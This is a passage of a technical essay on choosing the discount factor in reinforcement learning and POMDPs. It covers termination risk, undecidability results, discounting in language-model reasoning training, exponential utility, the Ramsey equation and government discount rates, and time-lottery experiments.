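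On this reading, γ is a fact about the world, so a chosen value can be wrong. A weekly γ of 0.9 would mean only 0.4% of patients survive a year. If patients face a 2% risk each year of dying from causes unrelated to the illness, the correct weekly γ is about 0.9996.

The equivalence requires the chance of ending to be constant and unaffected by the agent's actions. If the operation itself can kill the patient, that risk belongs in the transition probabilities, with death as a state. Lowering γ as well would count the risk twice.

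Discounting and random termination give the same expected total reward, but the totals can have different distributions. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is exactly 10. If the process instead ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the undiscounted total still averages 10 but has a standard deviation of about 9.5. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that depend on the whole distribution of the total, such as the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 0.05, the discounted version scores 10 and the version with random endings scores 5.5, so the two aren't interchangeable for someone who is averse to risk in the total.

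### Learning from limited data

An agent that learns from experience estimates values from noisy samples, and lowering γ reduces the variance of these estimates but adds bias. Suppose every reward includes independent noise with a variance of 1. The discounted return then has a noise variance of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), which is 5.3 when γ is 0.9 and 50.3 when it is 0.99. If two actions differ only in their immediate effects, the agent needs between nine and ten times as many trials at the higher γ to detect the difference equally reliably. But if an action's benefit arrives fifty steps later, a γ of 0.9 shrinks it to 0.5% of its size, and the agent will probably miss it.

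*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) measures bias and variance against the Blackwell discount factor. In a process with finitely many states and actions, this is a level above which raising γ further no longer changes the best policy. In the doctor's choice, if the patient stays well after a successful operation and stays seriously ill without one, operating is better than waiting whenever γ is above about 0.69. The bias is the value that can be lost by planning with a γ below the Blackwell level, even with a perfect model of the process. The variance is the further loss from planning with a model estimated from limited data.

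How much reward an agent loses by using a short horizon depends on the process. If actions don't influence which states follow, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand use this to justify treating each recommendation to a customer as a separate problem, as long as each one doesn't affect the outcomes of later ones.

They then tested the effect of hiding the state. They generated 10,000 random processes with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. With fewer observations, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall, and when every state looked the same, an agent with γ = 0 did as well as any other. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using PPO, a popular learning algorithm, and five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. With accurate sensors, 0.98 worked best. With moderately noisy sensors, a lower γ could do better, and with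 very noisy sensors, no γ worked well.

The results support trying a lower γ when data are poor, but they don't extend to every POMDP. In the random processes, the agent acted only on its latest observation, so it couldn't gather evidence over several steps. In the tiger problem, the agent can gather evidence this way, and lowering γ makes it open a door too soon.

When γ is a setting for learning, a designer can choose the value that trains the best policy, even if the objective used to judge that policy has a different γ or no discounting. In the pole experiment, the test was how much reward the trained agents collected, regardless of the γ used to train them.

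### Preferring reward sooner

Someone may also want good things earlier. The conditions of Koopmans and Epstein apply to this case, and only the person's own choices can determine γ. Pitis points out that reinforcement learning researchers instead had practical reasons for using a fixed γ below 1 for tasks that go on forever and γ = 1 for tasks that end. Nobody had established that a fixed γ suits preferences in general. Whether it is defensible to prefer earlier rewards and whether discounting can stand in for diminishing returns are separate questions.

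Suppose the patient with the 2% yearly risk also gives 3% less weight to a good week for each year of delay.

| Reason for discounting | What determines γ | Weekly γ for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| A finite sum | Nothing beyond the need to be below 1 | Any number below 1 |
| A chance of ending | The risk of ending | 0.9996 |
| Limited data | Which γ trains the best policy | Found by experiment |
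| A preference for sooner | The patient's choices | 0.9994 |

The risk and the preference both belong in the objective, so we multiply their factors. The product is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.951 per year, which is equivalent to 0.9990 per week and gives an effective horizon of almost twenty years. The factor of 0.9 used in the earlier examples has an effective horizon of ten weeks. Someone who chose 0.9 to make the arithmetic converge quickly, and then assumed the result reflected the patient's interests, would be giving almost no weight to most of her future.

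Small changes in γ matter most when γ is close to 1. A constant reward of 1 per step is worth 100 when γ is 0.990 and 111.1 when it is 0.991, a rise of about 11%. Starting from 0.9, the same increase of 0.001 raises the value by only 1%. For a single reward 500 steps away, increasing γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the present value by 66%.

These changes don't always affect the decision, because a higher γ raises the value of every constant stream by the same percentage. The decision can change when the options differ in timing, as in the doctor's four-week comparison, where waiting and operating tie at a γ of about 0.910. Reporting the values of γ at which the decision changes is more informative than reporting a single value.

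### Average reward as the alternative

Some systems should run indefinitely, with no real chance of ending and no reason to favour early rewards. The natural objective is then average reward per step, which is closely related to discounting. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. The weights become more even as γ rises. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) note in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* that the best attainable weighted average approaches the best long-run average as γ approaches 1.

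The long-run average reward does not depend on the rewards in any finite stretch, so Yu and Bertsekas look for Blackwell optimal policies, which are optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1. A finite MDP always has such a policy. Over a continuous range of beliefs, the threshold may differ between beliefs and get arbitrarily close to 1, in which case no single threshold below 1 works for all of them.

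Average reward is also harder to analyse when the state is hidden. A planner can't estimate the long-run average from the first H steps alone, however large H is. Without γ, the Bellman update isn't guaranteed to shrink errors either. The usual approach is to look for a number g and a function h that satisfy

g + h(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + Σ Pr(o | b, a) h(b′) ].

Here g is the best average reward, and h(b) measures how much better or worse it is to start from belief b than from other beliefs. (If the best average depends on where the agent starts, g must vary too and needs its own equation.) These equations always have a solution for a finite MDP, but Yu and Bertsekas warn that they may have none for a POMDP, and that no finite procedure finds one in general.

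Mathematicians usually guarantee a solution by assuming that the process mixes enough for its starting state to stop mattering. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) explains that the classical versions of this assumption are unsuitable for beliefs, and gives other conditions under which a policy that is nearly optimal for a high enough γ is also nearly optimal for the average. Yu and Bertsekas instead calculate a lower bound on the average cost. They imagine a controller that receives extra information about the hidden state, which makes its problem simple enough to solve with the methods for finite MDPs. Since extra information can't hurt, the real agent's average cost can't be lower than this controller's.

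### What no algorithm can decide

In 1999 Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that it is undecidable whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. Their proof covers discounted reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward, and the probability of reaching a goal or avoiding bad states. People sometimes summarise this as "POMDPs are undecidable", which leaves out the important distinction between exact and approximate answers.

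| Objective | Can an algorithm always decide whether a policy beats the threshold? | Can an algorithm always approximate the best value? |
|---|---|---|
| Total over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted sum, infinite horizon | No | Yes |
| Undiscounted total, infinite horizon | No | No |
| Long-run average | No | No |

Discounting makes an infinite sum of rewards possible to approximate, because rewards far enough in the future add very little to it. As Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) explain in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, a planner can replace the infinite problem with a finite one. With rewards of at most 6 and γ = 0.9, 83 steps are enough to keep the error below 0.01. The calculation may still be infeasible in practice, since a plan of that length with two possible signals at each step has about 10²⁵ decision points.

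An algorithm can approximate expected discounted reward to any accuracy and still be unable to determine whether it exceeds 40. If the true value is 40.001 or 39.999, a close enough approximation is enough to tell which side of 40 it is on. But if it is exactly 40, every approximation's margin of error includes values above and below 40, so the algorithm can never determine whether a closer approximation would settle the question. Latha and colleagues confirm that this threshold question is undecidable even though the value can be approximated. The undecidability makes no practical difference to a doctor who would accept an error of 0.001.

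The result for average reward is more serious because it also rules out approximation, even when the agent receives no signals. No general method can therefore determine how close γ must be to 1 for discounting to approximate the average. If one existed, an algorithm could compute the discounted value for that γ and multiply it by 1 − γ to approximate the average, which the result rules out.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved that some finite-memory policy always comes as close as desired to the best average. A computer that tries every such policy in turn will eventually reach a good one, but there is no general way to check that it has. Asadi and colleagues consider an easier special case, POMDPs in which the agent has some chance at every step of seeing the state exactly. They give an algorithm that approximates the average in exponential time and prove that no method can be fundamentally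 faster in the worst case.

The limits also depend on which policies are allowed. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports that for stationary policies, which follow one fixed rule at every step, the threshold question becomes NP-complete, and so decidable, under both discounted and average reward. The undecidability result applies to policies that can also depend on the time or the history.

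### Which discount factors people use now

Outside language models, high values of γ are common. Lefebvre and Durand took their 0.98 from the recommended settings for the pole-balancing task, and they observe that newcomers to the field tend to copy the large values used for Atari games. In applications with little real-world data, practitioners often treat each decision separately, which amounts to setting γ to 0.

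Language models are usually trained without discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. This is mathematically sound because every answer ends, which keeps the total reward finite. In many set-ups the model receives a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. With γ = 1, that reward is the same however long the answer is. A lower γ would multiply it by γ^(T−1), where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words, written one at a time) in the answer.

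| γ per token | Weight on a correct answer of 1,000 tokens | Weight on a correct answer of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Here γ mainly expresses the designer's preference for shorter answers, since neither convergence nor a chance of the episode ending requires it. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, it doesn't always discourage length. A wrong answer that earns 0 still earns 0 after discounting, so the model has no reason to keep it short. If a wrong answer earns −1, discounting favours longer wrong answers because they postpone the penalty.

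Interest in reintroducing discounting grew with models that reason at length before answering. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that such models may need discounting because they can write a great deal even when asked for 2 + 3. When a model samples many answers and a checker picks the best, accuracy keeps improving with more samples, but discounted accuracy rises and then falls. The paper also suggests training one model with several discount factors, each paired with an instruction, such as to work as quickly as possible.

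Later experiments found that discounting shortens answers. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounted models gave shorter responses than undiscounted ones and matched their accuracy on average. The researchers tuned the other training settings for the undiscounted method, which if anything worked against discounting. But they also tried several values of γ and, among those whose training accuracy did not fall behind, reported only the one with the shortest answers. The result therefore shows that a suitable γ exists, but finding it took a search. In a separate test of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, lower values of γ reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy.

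*GEM* (2025) applied discounting to turns in a game instead of tokens. A model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With smaller values of γ, it took fewer turns and approached the roughly 5.6 turns expected of binary search, which halves the range each time. Rewarding success alone would not have taught the model to use fewer turns, because a slow search also finds the number eventually. *GEM* argues that this incentive is incompatible with GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task, and that people who use GRPO have had to limit the number of turns instead. However, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* used GRPO with a discount that favoured shorter successful answers, so GRPO is compatible with at least some forms of discounting.

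*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave different rewards different discount factors. A low γ worked better for a penalty on repetition, because it tied the penalty to the words that had just caused it. The reward for correctness needed a higher γ, so that good early reasoning steps still got credit for the answer they led to. When that γ was too low, the model switched approaches more often, quickly dropping any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

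## In what sense does discounting stand in for diminishing returns?

A discounted sum gives less weight to each later unit of reward, much as a concave utility function gives less weight to each additional unit, and in some problems the two rank every option identically. None of the four usual reasons for discounting refers to diminishing marginal returns, but two other arguments lead from them to a discount factor. One is based on how much reward the agent has already collected, and the other on how rich people will be when the next reward arrives. Each depends on conditions that many decision problems don't meet.

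### Counting units of reward

Suppose an agent receives one unit of reward per step for n steps and nothing afterwards. Its discounted return is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1) = (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ).

This is a concave function of n, because each extra step adds only γ times as much as the step before it. With γ = 0.9:

| Steps (n) | Discounted return | Added by the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.51 | 6.51 |
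| 20 | 8.78 | 2.27 |
| 30 | 9.58 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 9.85 | 0.28 |

The curve also affects choices between gambles. Suppose a patient's reward is 1 for every week of life. One treatment gives her 10 weeks for certain, and another gives her either 2 or 24 weeks with equal probability. The second gives 13 weeks on average, but its expected discounted return is 5.55, compared with 6.51 for the first. A doctor who maximises the discounted sum therefore chooses the certain 10 weeks. A patient with no preference for earlier rewards might make the same choice because each further week adds less to her utility than the last.

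### Exponential utility of the total

The utility function that matches this curve is the exponential one,

U(x) = (1 − e^(−ax))/a,

where x is the total reward and a is a positive number that controls how sharply the curve bends. If we split the total into a reward r received now and an amount x received later, then

U(r + x) = U(r) + e^(−ar) × U(x).

The right-hand side is (1 − e^(−ar))/a + e^(−ar)(1 − e^(−ax))/a. The two terms in e^(−ar)/a cancel, leaving (1 − e^(−a(r+x)))/a, which is U(r + x), the left-hand side.

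The identity is a special case of the reward-and-multiplier form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived. The factor e^(−ar) depends on the reward the agent has just received, not on how much time has passed. If a is about 0.105, a reward of 1 multiplies the utility of everything later by 0.9, and a reward of 5 multiplies it by 0.59. A reward of 0 leaves it unchanged, however long the step lasts.

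With one unit of reward per step, the factor is e^(−a) every time. We can set γ = e^(−a), which gives a = 0.105 when γ = 0.9. After n steps, the exponential utility is (1 − γ^n)/a and the discounted return is (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ). The first is 0.949 times the second for every n, so the two models agree on every choice about how long the flow should last.

*Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) writes the risk-averse exponential utility as −γ^w, where w is the total reward and γ lies between 0 and 1. If each step earns one unit of reward, w equals the number of steps n, and this γ equals the discount factor. The paper also notes that when no reward is negative, the best attainable expected utility is finite for any such γ. Exponential utility can therefore give an endless sum of rewards a finite value, as discounting does.

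*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) points out that exponential utility turns added rewards into multiplied ones. Exponential utility can never exceed 1/a, and at a total reward of x it is e^(−ax)/a below that limit. With a = 0.105, each further unit of reward closes about a tenth of the remaining gap. Similarly, in a discounted stream of ones with γ = 0.9, each further step closes a tenth of the gap between the sum so far and its limit of 10.

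### Why the flow has to be steady

Applying the identity repeatedly to a series of rewards gives

U(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …) = U(r₀) + e^(−ar₀)U(r₁) + e^(−a(r₀+r₁))U(r₂) + …

With diminishing returns, the weight on each term depends on the total of the earlier rewards. In a discounted sum, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, and depend only on the number of earlier steps. The two sets of weights match if every step brings the same reward c and γ = e^(−ac), because the number of steps is then proportional to the reward received so far. It is no longer proportional if the agent goes through idle stretches or receives its reward in lumps.

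The right γ also depends on how fast reward arrives. For a curve that gives γ = 0.9 at one unit per step, γ should be 0.81 at two units per step and about 0.95 at half a unit. No single γ is therefore right for two policies that earn reward at different rates, even if both rates are steady. A designer who wants γ to represent diminishing returns has to know the rate in advance, which is awkward when the agent's job is to find a policy that earns reward faster.

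Whether discounting can stand in for diminishing returns also depends on the shape of the utility curve. If utility were the square root of total reward, the second unit would add 41% as much as the first, the third 77% as much as the second, and the hundred-and-first 99.5% as much as the hundredth. This ratio would climb towards 1, so no constant γ could reproduce it, even with a steady flow of reward.

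Exponential utility also lets an agent ignore the reward it has already collected, which it would have to track with most other concave functions. If that reward totals R, the identity multiplies the utility of everything still to come by e^(−aR), which leaves the ranking of future gambles unchanged. This is why, as *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* reports for processes without negative rewards, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under exponential utility.

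Someone may be impatient and also get less from each further unit, and so apply exponential utility to a return that is already discounted. Writing the curvature as a subscript, the identity becomes

U_a(r + γx) = U_a(r) + γe^(−ar) × U_γa(x).

The curvature shrinks by a factor of γ at every step. If it starts at 0.105 and γ is 0.9, it is 0.037 after ten steps and 0.0005 after fifty, so the agent is almost indifferent to risk late in the process. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that a planner can still work backwards by using a different utility function at each step, but is no longer guaranteed a single rule for all steps. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about the best policy, so two agents in the same state with the same preferences may have to act differently if one has been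 running longer.

### When people expect to be richer

The second argument comes from economics and doesn't involve adding up past rewards. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) studied how much a nation should save. If people will be richer in the future, an extra pound will benefit them less than it would now. So even someone who cares equally about present and future well-being has a reason to give future pounds less weight.

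Suppose consumption, the amount of goods and services a person uses in a year, is c₀ now and grows at a rate of g, so that it reaches c₀(1 + g)^t after t years. Suppose also that the utility of one more unit, the marginal utility, is proportional to c^(−η). The number η is an elasticity, which means that a 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about η%. Substituting the first expression into the second shows that an extra unit in year t is worth

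(1 + g)^(−ηt)

of an extra unit now. This is a discount factor of (1 + g)^(−η) per year.

With growth of 2% and η = 2, the discount factor is about 0.961 a year, or 0.14 over fifty years. By then the person is 2.69 times as rich, so marginal utility is 1/2.69², or about one seventh, of its present level.

Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, illustrates η with a thought experiment by the economist Atkinson. Money passes from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000, but some of it is lost on the way. If η is 1, the transfer is worth making as long as more than 40% of the money arrives. If η is 2, it is worth making even if only 17% arrives. Estimates of η vary widely. Greaves cites a range of 2 to 4 from insurance choices, while British tax policy implied 1.97 in 1973–4 and 1.3 to 1.4 in the late 1990s. Differences in η compound over time. With growth of 2%, the weight on a unit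 fifty years away is 0.37 if η is 1 and 0.02 if η is 4.

### The Ramsey equation

People may also have a pure time preference, giving less weight to well-being only because it comes later. If that weight falls at a rate of δ, the worth of an extra unit of consumption at time t is proportional to e^(−δt) × c(t)^(−η). The logarithm of this is −δt − η ln c(t), and ln c(t) rises at the rate of growth, g. The worth of the extra unit therefore falls at a rate of

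r = δ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey equation, where δ is the discount rate on utility and r is the discount rate on goods. The equation treats time as continuous, so with δ = 0 the example above gives a rate of 4% and a yearly factor of 0.9608, almost the same as the 0.9612 from yearly steps. Ramsey thought it indefensible to discount later enjoyments and began by assuming δ = 0, though he included a discount rate on utility later in the paper.

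Greaves lists the values used by the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, by two of its best-known critics, Nordhaus and Weitzman, and by official guidance in France and Britain. Greaves's table gives the British rate as 4.5%, but the parts of that rate add up to 3.5%.

| Where the values come from | δ | η | g | ηg | r | Share of r due to diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
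| Stern Review (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 93% |
| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2 | 2% | 4% | 5% | 80% |
| Weitzman (2007) | 2% | 2 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 67% |
| France, Lebègue report (2005) | 0% | 2 | 2% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Britain, Green Book (2003) | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 2% | 3.5% | 57% |

Diminishing returns account for more than half of the discount rate in every row. The Stern Review's δ of 0.1% represents an annual risk of human extinction, and so a chance that the process ends, rather than a preference for earlier well-being.

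HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* similarly divides the British rate into time preference and a "wealth effect". In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended lowering g from 2% to 1.5% and raising η from 1 to 1.25. Together, these changes lower the wealth effect, which is the product of g and η, only from 2% to 1.875%. They also warned against taking the equation too literally, and checked its result against market interest rates, a survey and other countries' guidance before recommending an overall rate of 3%. In September 2026, Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury would adopt that rate in place of 3.5%.

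The same reasoning can supply a γ for a POMDP. Suppose a program decides when a household's battery should sell electricity, and its reward is the money earned. The household's consumption grows by 2% a year for reasons unrelated to the battery, and η is 2. Diminishing returns then justify a γ of 0.961 per year, or about 0.9999 per day. A γ of 0.99 per day would give money a year away only 2.5% of the weight of money today. Diminishing returns alone would justify that only if the household's consumption grew more than sixfold every year. A γ that low would need some other reason, such as a shortage of data.

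### What the growth argument needs

The battery suits the argument because its earnings are small compared with the household's budget. The Ramsey equation uses the marginal utility at the level of consumption people would have reached anyway, so it is accurate only for small changes. Suppose consumption is 100 now and will be 269 in fifty years, with η still at 2. One extra unit in year fifty is worth 0.138 of a unit now. At that rate, another 269 units in year fifty would be worth 37 units now. They are actually worth half that, about 19, because marginal utility keeps falling as consumption doubles from 269 to 538.

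Greaves argues that the equation is still useful for large decisions. Under plausible assumptions, it shows whether a plan does too much or too little, though not by how much. A planner can then test a series of plans until they find one that neither doing more nor doing less would improve.

In *Discounting*, Heal argues that someone assessing a small project, such as the conservation of one forest, should discount the goods it provides at the rate r, while someone planning a whole economy should include the utility function in the model and discount utility at the rate δ. An agent in a POMDP may be in either position. The battery program is like the person assessing a small project, but an agent that manages someone's entire income is like the planner, because its policy determines how rich that person becomes.

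In that second case, the growth rate depends on δ. A person with a lower δ saves more, which changes how fast consumption grows and therefore changes ηg. *Changing the Discount Rate by Adjusting the Pure Rate of Time Preference* (Lee, McKitrick and Stengos, 2023) shows that, as a result, r moves by less than δ in a standard growth model until the economy reaches a steady state. The paper estimates from American data that since 1980 a one-point change in δ has gone with a change of about 0.9 points in r, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a full point.

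The discount factor is constant only if growth is also steady. If consumption grows by 2% a year for 25 years and then stops growing, the weight on an extra unit falls to 0.37 and stays there. If consumption shrinks, the factor is greater than 1. When consumption falls by 1% a year and η = 2, an extra unit next year is worth 1.02 units now, and one in fifty years is worth 2.73. Someone who expects to be poorer later should save for then even if they are slightly impatient, since r is negative as long as δ is below 2%.

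Finally, the equation treats consumption as a single good. Suppose people will have 2% more manufactured goods each year but 1% less unspoiled countryside, and that each has its own utility function with η = 2. The yearly discount factor is then 0.961 for manufactured goods and 1.02 for countryside. A single γ can't equal both, so the modeller has to raise the price of countryside over time when converting it into reward. Greaves warns that analysts often use present prices instead, based on what people today say they would pay. That undervalues goods that are becoming scarce, even if people will be better off overall.

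### Goods or utility?

Whether diminishing returns belong in γ depends on what the reward measures. If it measures an amount of goods, such as pounds or litres of water, γ may have to include both δ and ηg. If it measures utility, γ should include only δ, because the reward function already reflects how much the goods are worth to the recipient. The discount rates on goods and utility are equal if utility is linear or consumption stays constant. Otherwise, Heal warns, a high discount rate on goods can't justify discounting utility.

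Suppose a modeller gives each year a reward of −1/c, a utility function with η = 2. If consumption grows 2% a year, an extra unit of consumption in fifty years adds 0.138 times as much reward as an extra unit now. If the modeller also sets γ to 0.961 because people will be richer, the weight becomes 0.138 × 0.138, or about 0.02. This counts the same diminishing returns twice and gives the future unit only a seventh of the weight it should have.

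A designer can make the same mistake when counting past rewards. Suppose the designer gives the agent rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on for successive units because each is worth less than the one before, and then sets γ to 0.9 for the same reason. Ten units, one per step, now have a discounted return of 4.62 instead of 6.51.

Health spending shows how much the choice can matter. The current Green Book discounts health benefits at 1.5% rather than 3.5% because it considers the wealth effect irrelevant to them. A year in good health is a gain in well-being, and that gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. Freeman and Groom accept this logic but would prefer one rate for all departments, so they recommend converting health into money at each date and then discounting the money in the usual way. If the value of health in money rises by 2% a year, as current guidance assumes, this gives almost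 the same answer as discounting health at 1.5%.

Suppose a year of good health is worth £50,000 today, and a programme will provide one in thirty years' time.

| Method | Present value |
|---|---|
| Discount the health benefit at 1.5% | £31,990 |
| Let its price rise by 2% a year, then discount the money at 3.5% | £32,270 |
| Keep today's price and discount at 3.5% | £17,810 |

The third method discounts the benefit because people will be richer, but doesn't account for how much more richer people would pay for the same year of health. A reward function in pounds has the same problem if it fixes the price of a healthy year at the start and uses only γ to adjust for time.

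## When does discounting give the wrong answer about diminishing returns?

Discounting matches exponential utility when reward arrives at one unit per step without a break. The two can disagree when reward comes in lumps, starts late or depends on chance. The table compares three plans with γ = 0.9. Its last column uses the matching exponential utility, scaled so that the first unit is worth 1. A total of x units then has a utility of 10(1 − 0.9^x).

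| Plan | Discounted return | Exponential utility of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten units at once | 10 | 6.51 |
| One unit per step for ever | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing for ten steps, then one unit per step for ever | 3.49 | 10 |

The discounted sum gives the lump and the endless flow the same value because every unit in the lump arrives at step 0 and gets full weight. With diminishing returns, the tenth unit of the lump adds only 39% as much as the first. The discounted sum also ranks the delayed flow far below the lump, while exponential utility ranks it well above. Under diminishing returns, a unit's value depends on how much the recipient already has. The recipient gains nothing during the ten idle steps, so the first unit is worth as much at step 10 as it would have been at step 0, but discounting reduces its value because time has passed.

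Someone may still prefer the lump to the delayed flow, but only because they are impatient or because the process might end before the flow begins.

Larger lumps make the disagreement worse. Fifty units at once have a discounted return of 50, five times that of the endless flow, but an exponential utility of only 9.95. An agent that maximises the discounted sum would give up the endless flow for any lump above ten units, while an agent with this exponential utility would not accept a lump of any size in exchange.

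### Gambles over amounts

Suppose an agent can have ten units now, or toss a coin now for twenty units or nothing. Each option has an expected discounted sum of 10. Under exponential utility, the certain ten units score 6.51 and the toss scores ½ × 8.78 = 4.39, so the toss is as good as about 5.5 units for certain. Changing γ can't correct this, because it multiplies payments that arrive at the same step equally.

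The doctor preferred 10 certain weeks of life to an even chance of 2 or 24 only because the extra weeks came last, and so were discounted most. When all the units arrive at once, discounting does not produce this caution.

Koenig, Muise and Sanner point out in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that maximising expected total reward amounts to assuming a linear utility function. People are typically more cautious than a linear utility function implies when they make one-off, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to try for the last prize on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. Planning for an oil spill or a spacecraft often involves such decisions.

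Koenig and colleagues warn that applying a utility function to each step's reward is not equivalent to applying it to the total. If ten units arrive at each of two steps, the exponential utility of all twenty units is 8.78, but the separate utilities add up to 13.03, which is more than the exponential function assigns to any total.

### Gambles over dates

Now suppose the agent can choose between receiving one unit of reward at step 10 for certain and receiving it at step 1 or step 19 with equal probability. The average delay is the same, but the certain date has a discounted return of 0.349, while the random date has an expected discounted return of ½ × (0.9 + 0.135) = 0.518. The agent therefore prefers the random date, and would choose a certain date instead only if it were step 6 or earlier.

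This happens because γ^t is a convex function of the delay. It falls steeply at first and then levels off, so receiving the unit nine steps early adds 0.551, while receiving it nine steps late subtracts only 0.214. The same convexity makes an agent risk-averse about when a stream of positive rewards stops and risk-seeking about when it starts.

The recipient gets one unit either way, so diminishing returns give no reason to prefer the random date. The preference would make sense if the process might end before the unit arrives. If γ = 0.9 represents a 10% risk of ending after each step, then 0.349 and 0.518 are the probabilities that the recipient gets the unit, and the random date really is better.

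Economists call a fixed prize with a random date a time lottery. Discounting predicts that people seek risk in these lotteries. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction and found that almost everyone violated it at least once. The 2018 revision of an earlier version, *Time Lotteries* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2014), describes the experiment. In a laboratory at the Wharton business school, 197 people answered five questions, each offering the same prize on two schedules with the same average delay but different amounts of risk. One question offered a prize in exactly two weeks, or in one week with probability 0.75 and five weeks with probability 0.25. The researchers paid each person for one randomly chosen question from the session.

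The last column shows what people would do if they answered every question by tossing a coin.

| | Delays of up to 12 weeks | Delays of up to 5 weeks | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the less risky date on the first question | 65.7% | 56.0% | 50% |
| Less risky choices over all five questions | 60.6% | 47.9% | 50% |
| Always chose the riskier date | 2.9% | 9.9% | 3.1% |
| Always chose the less risky date | 12.4% | 3.3% | 3.1% |

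Almost everyone violated the prediction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because people choosing at random would violate it too. With short delays, the choices as a whole look close to random, which is unsurprising because discounting implies near-indifference over a few weeks. At a weekly γ of 0.99, the riskier date in the two-week question is better by only 0.015% of the prize.

The results for longer delays are better evidence. About two thirds of the people in the longer-delay group chose the certain date on the first question, even though longer delays should have made the riskier dates more attractive. People who avoided ordinary gambles over money also tended to avoid risky dates, which the discounted model does not predict. A wish to plan ahead does little to explain the pattern, because a die roll at the end of the session determined the payment date.

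DeJarnette and colleagues also cite earlier surveys with hypothetical payments. About a third of the business owners in one survey, and most respondents in another, avoided risk about when a payment would arrive. Foraging animals, however, tend to seek risk about timing.

### Would another way of discounting help?

A different discount curve can't remove the problem. DeJarnette and colleagues prove in their *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* (2020) that an agent seeks risk over dates exactly when its discount weights form a convex curve. To always avoid such risk, the agent would need a concave curve, whose drops never get smaller. If the weight fell from 1 to 0.9 in the first step, it would have to fall by at least 0.1 in every later step, and would reach zero by step 10. A curve that keeps falling but stays positive forever therefore can't be concave.

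An alternative is to keep the discounting of certain dates and change how the agent evaluates random ones. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, replace a random date T with the certain date that the agent considers equally good, and then discount as usual. They require that a longer delay is never better and that adding the same independent delay to two options doesn't change which is preferred. With a continuity condition, these requirements allow the formula

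K_c(T) = (1/c) ln E[e^(cT)]

for any number c, as well as weighted averages of such formulas. As c approaches zero, K_c approaches the average date. The next table applies three values of c to the unit that arrives at step 1 or step 19.

| c | Equivalent certain date | Present value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.105 (expected discounted return) | 6.25 | 0.518 |
| 0 (average date) | 10 | 0.349 |
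| 0.105 | 13.75 | 0.235 |

All three agents discount known dates in the same way, so how someone trades off known delays doesn't show how they feel about uncertain ones. The usual objective averages the discount weights, which selects the first row.

Avoiding risk over dates may have a drawback, however. Suppose one coin toss gives 20 units now on heads or 10 units next step on tails, and another gives 10 now or 20 next step. The first seems better because it pairs the larger prize with the earlier date. DeJarnette and colleagues call this preference stochastic impatience. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first toss is worth 20 or 9 and the second is worth 10 or 18. The first has the higher average but also the worst outcome, so a cautious enough agent chooses the second.

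DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, in a very broad class of models, anyone who avoids even one risky date must violate stochastic impatience somewhere. In reply, *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) gives conditions under which an expected-utility maximizer satisfies stochastic impatience and always avoids risk over dates. The conflict therefore depends on a model's other assumptions, so it isn't a general argument for accepting the discounted sum's preference for random dates.

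### Six agents and six best plans

Delay and risk can also interact. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes an agent on a grid that can move only up or right and stops at one of six targets. Farther targets take longer to reach, and all but one give either of two rewards with equal probability.

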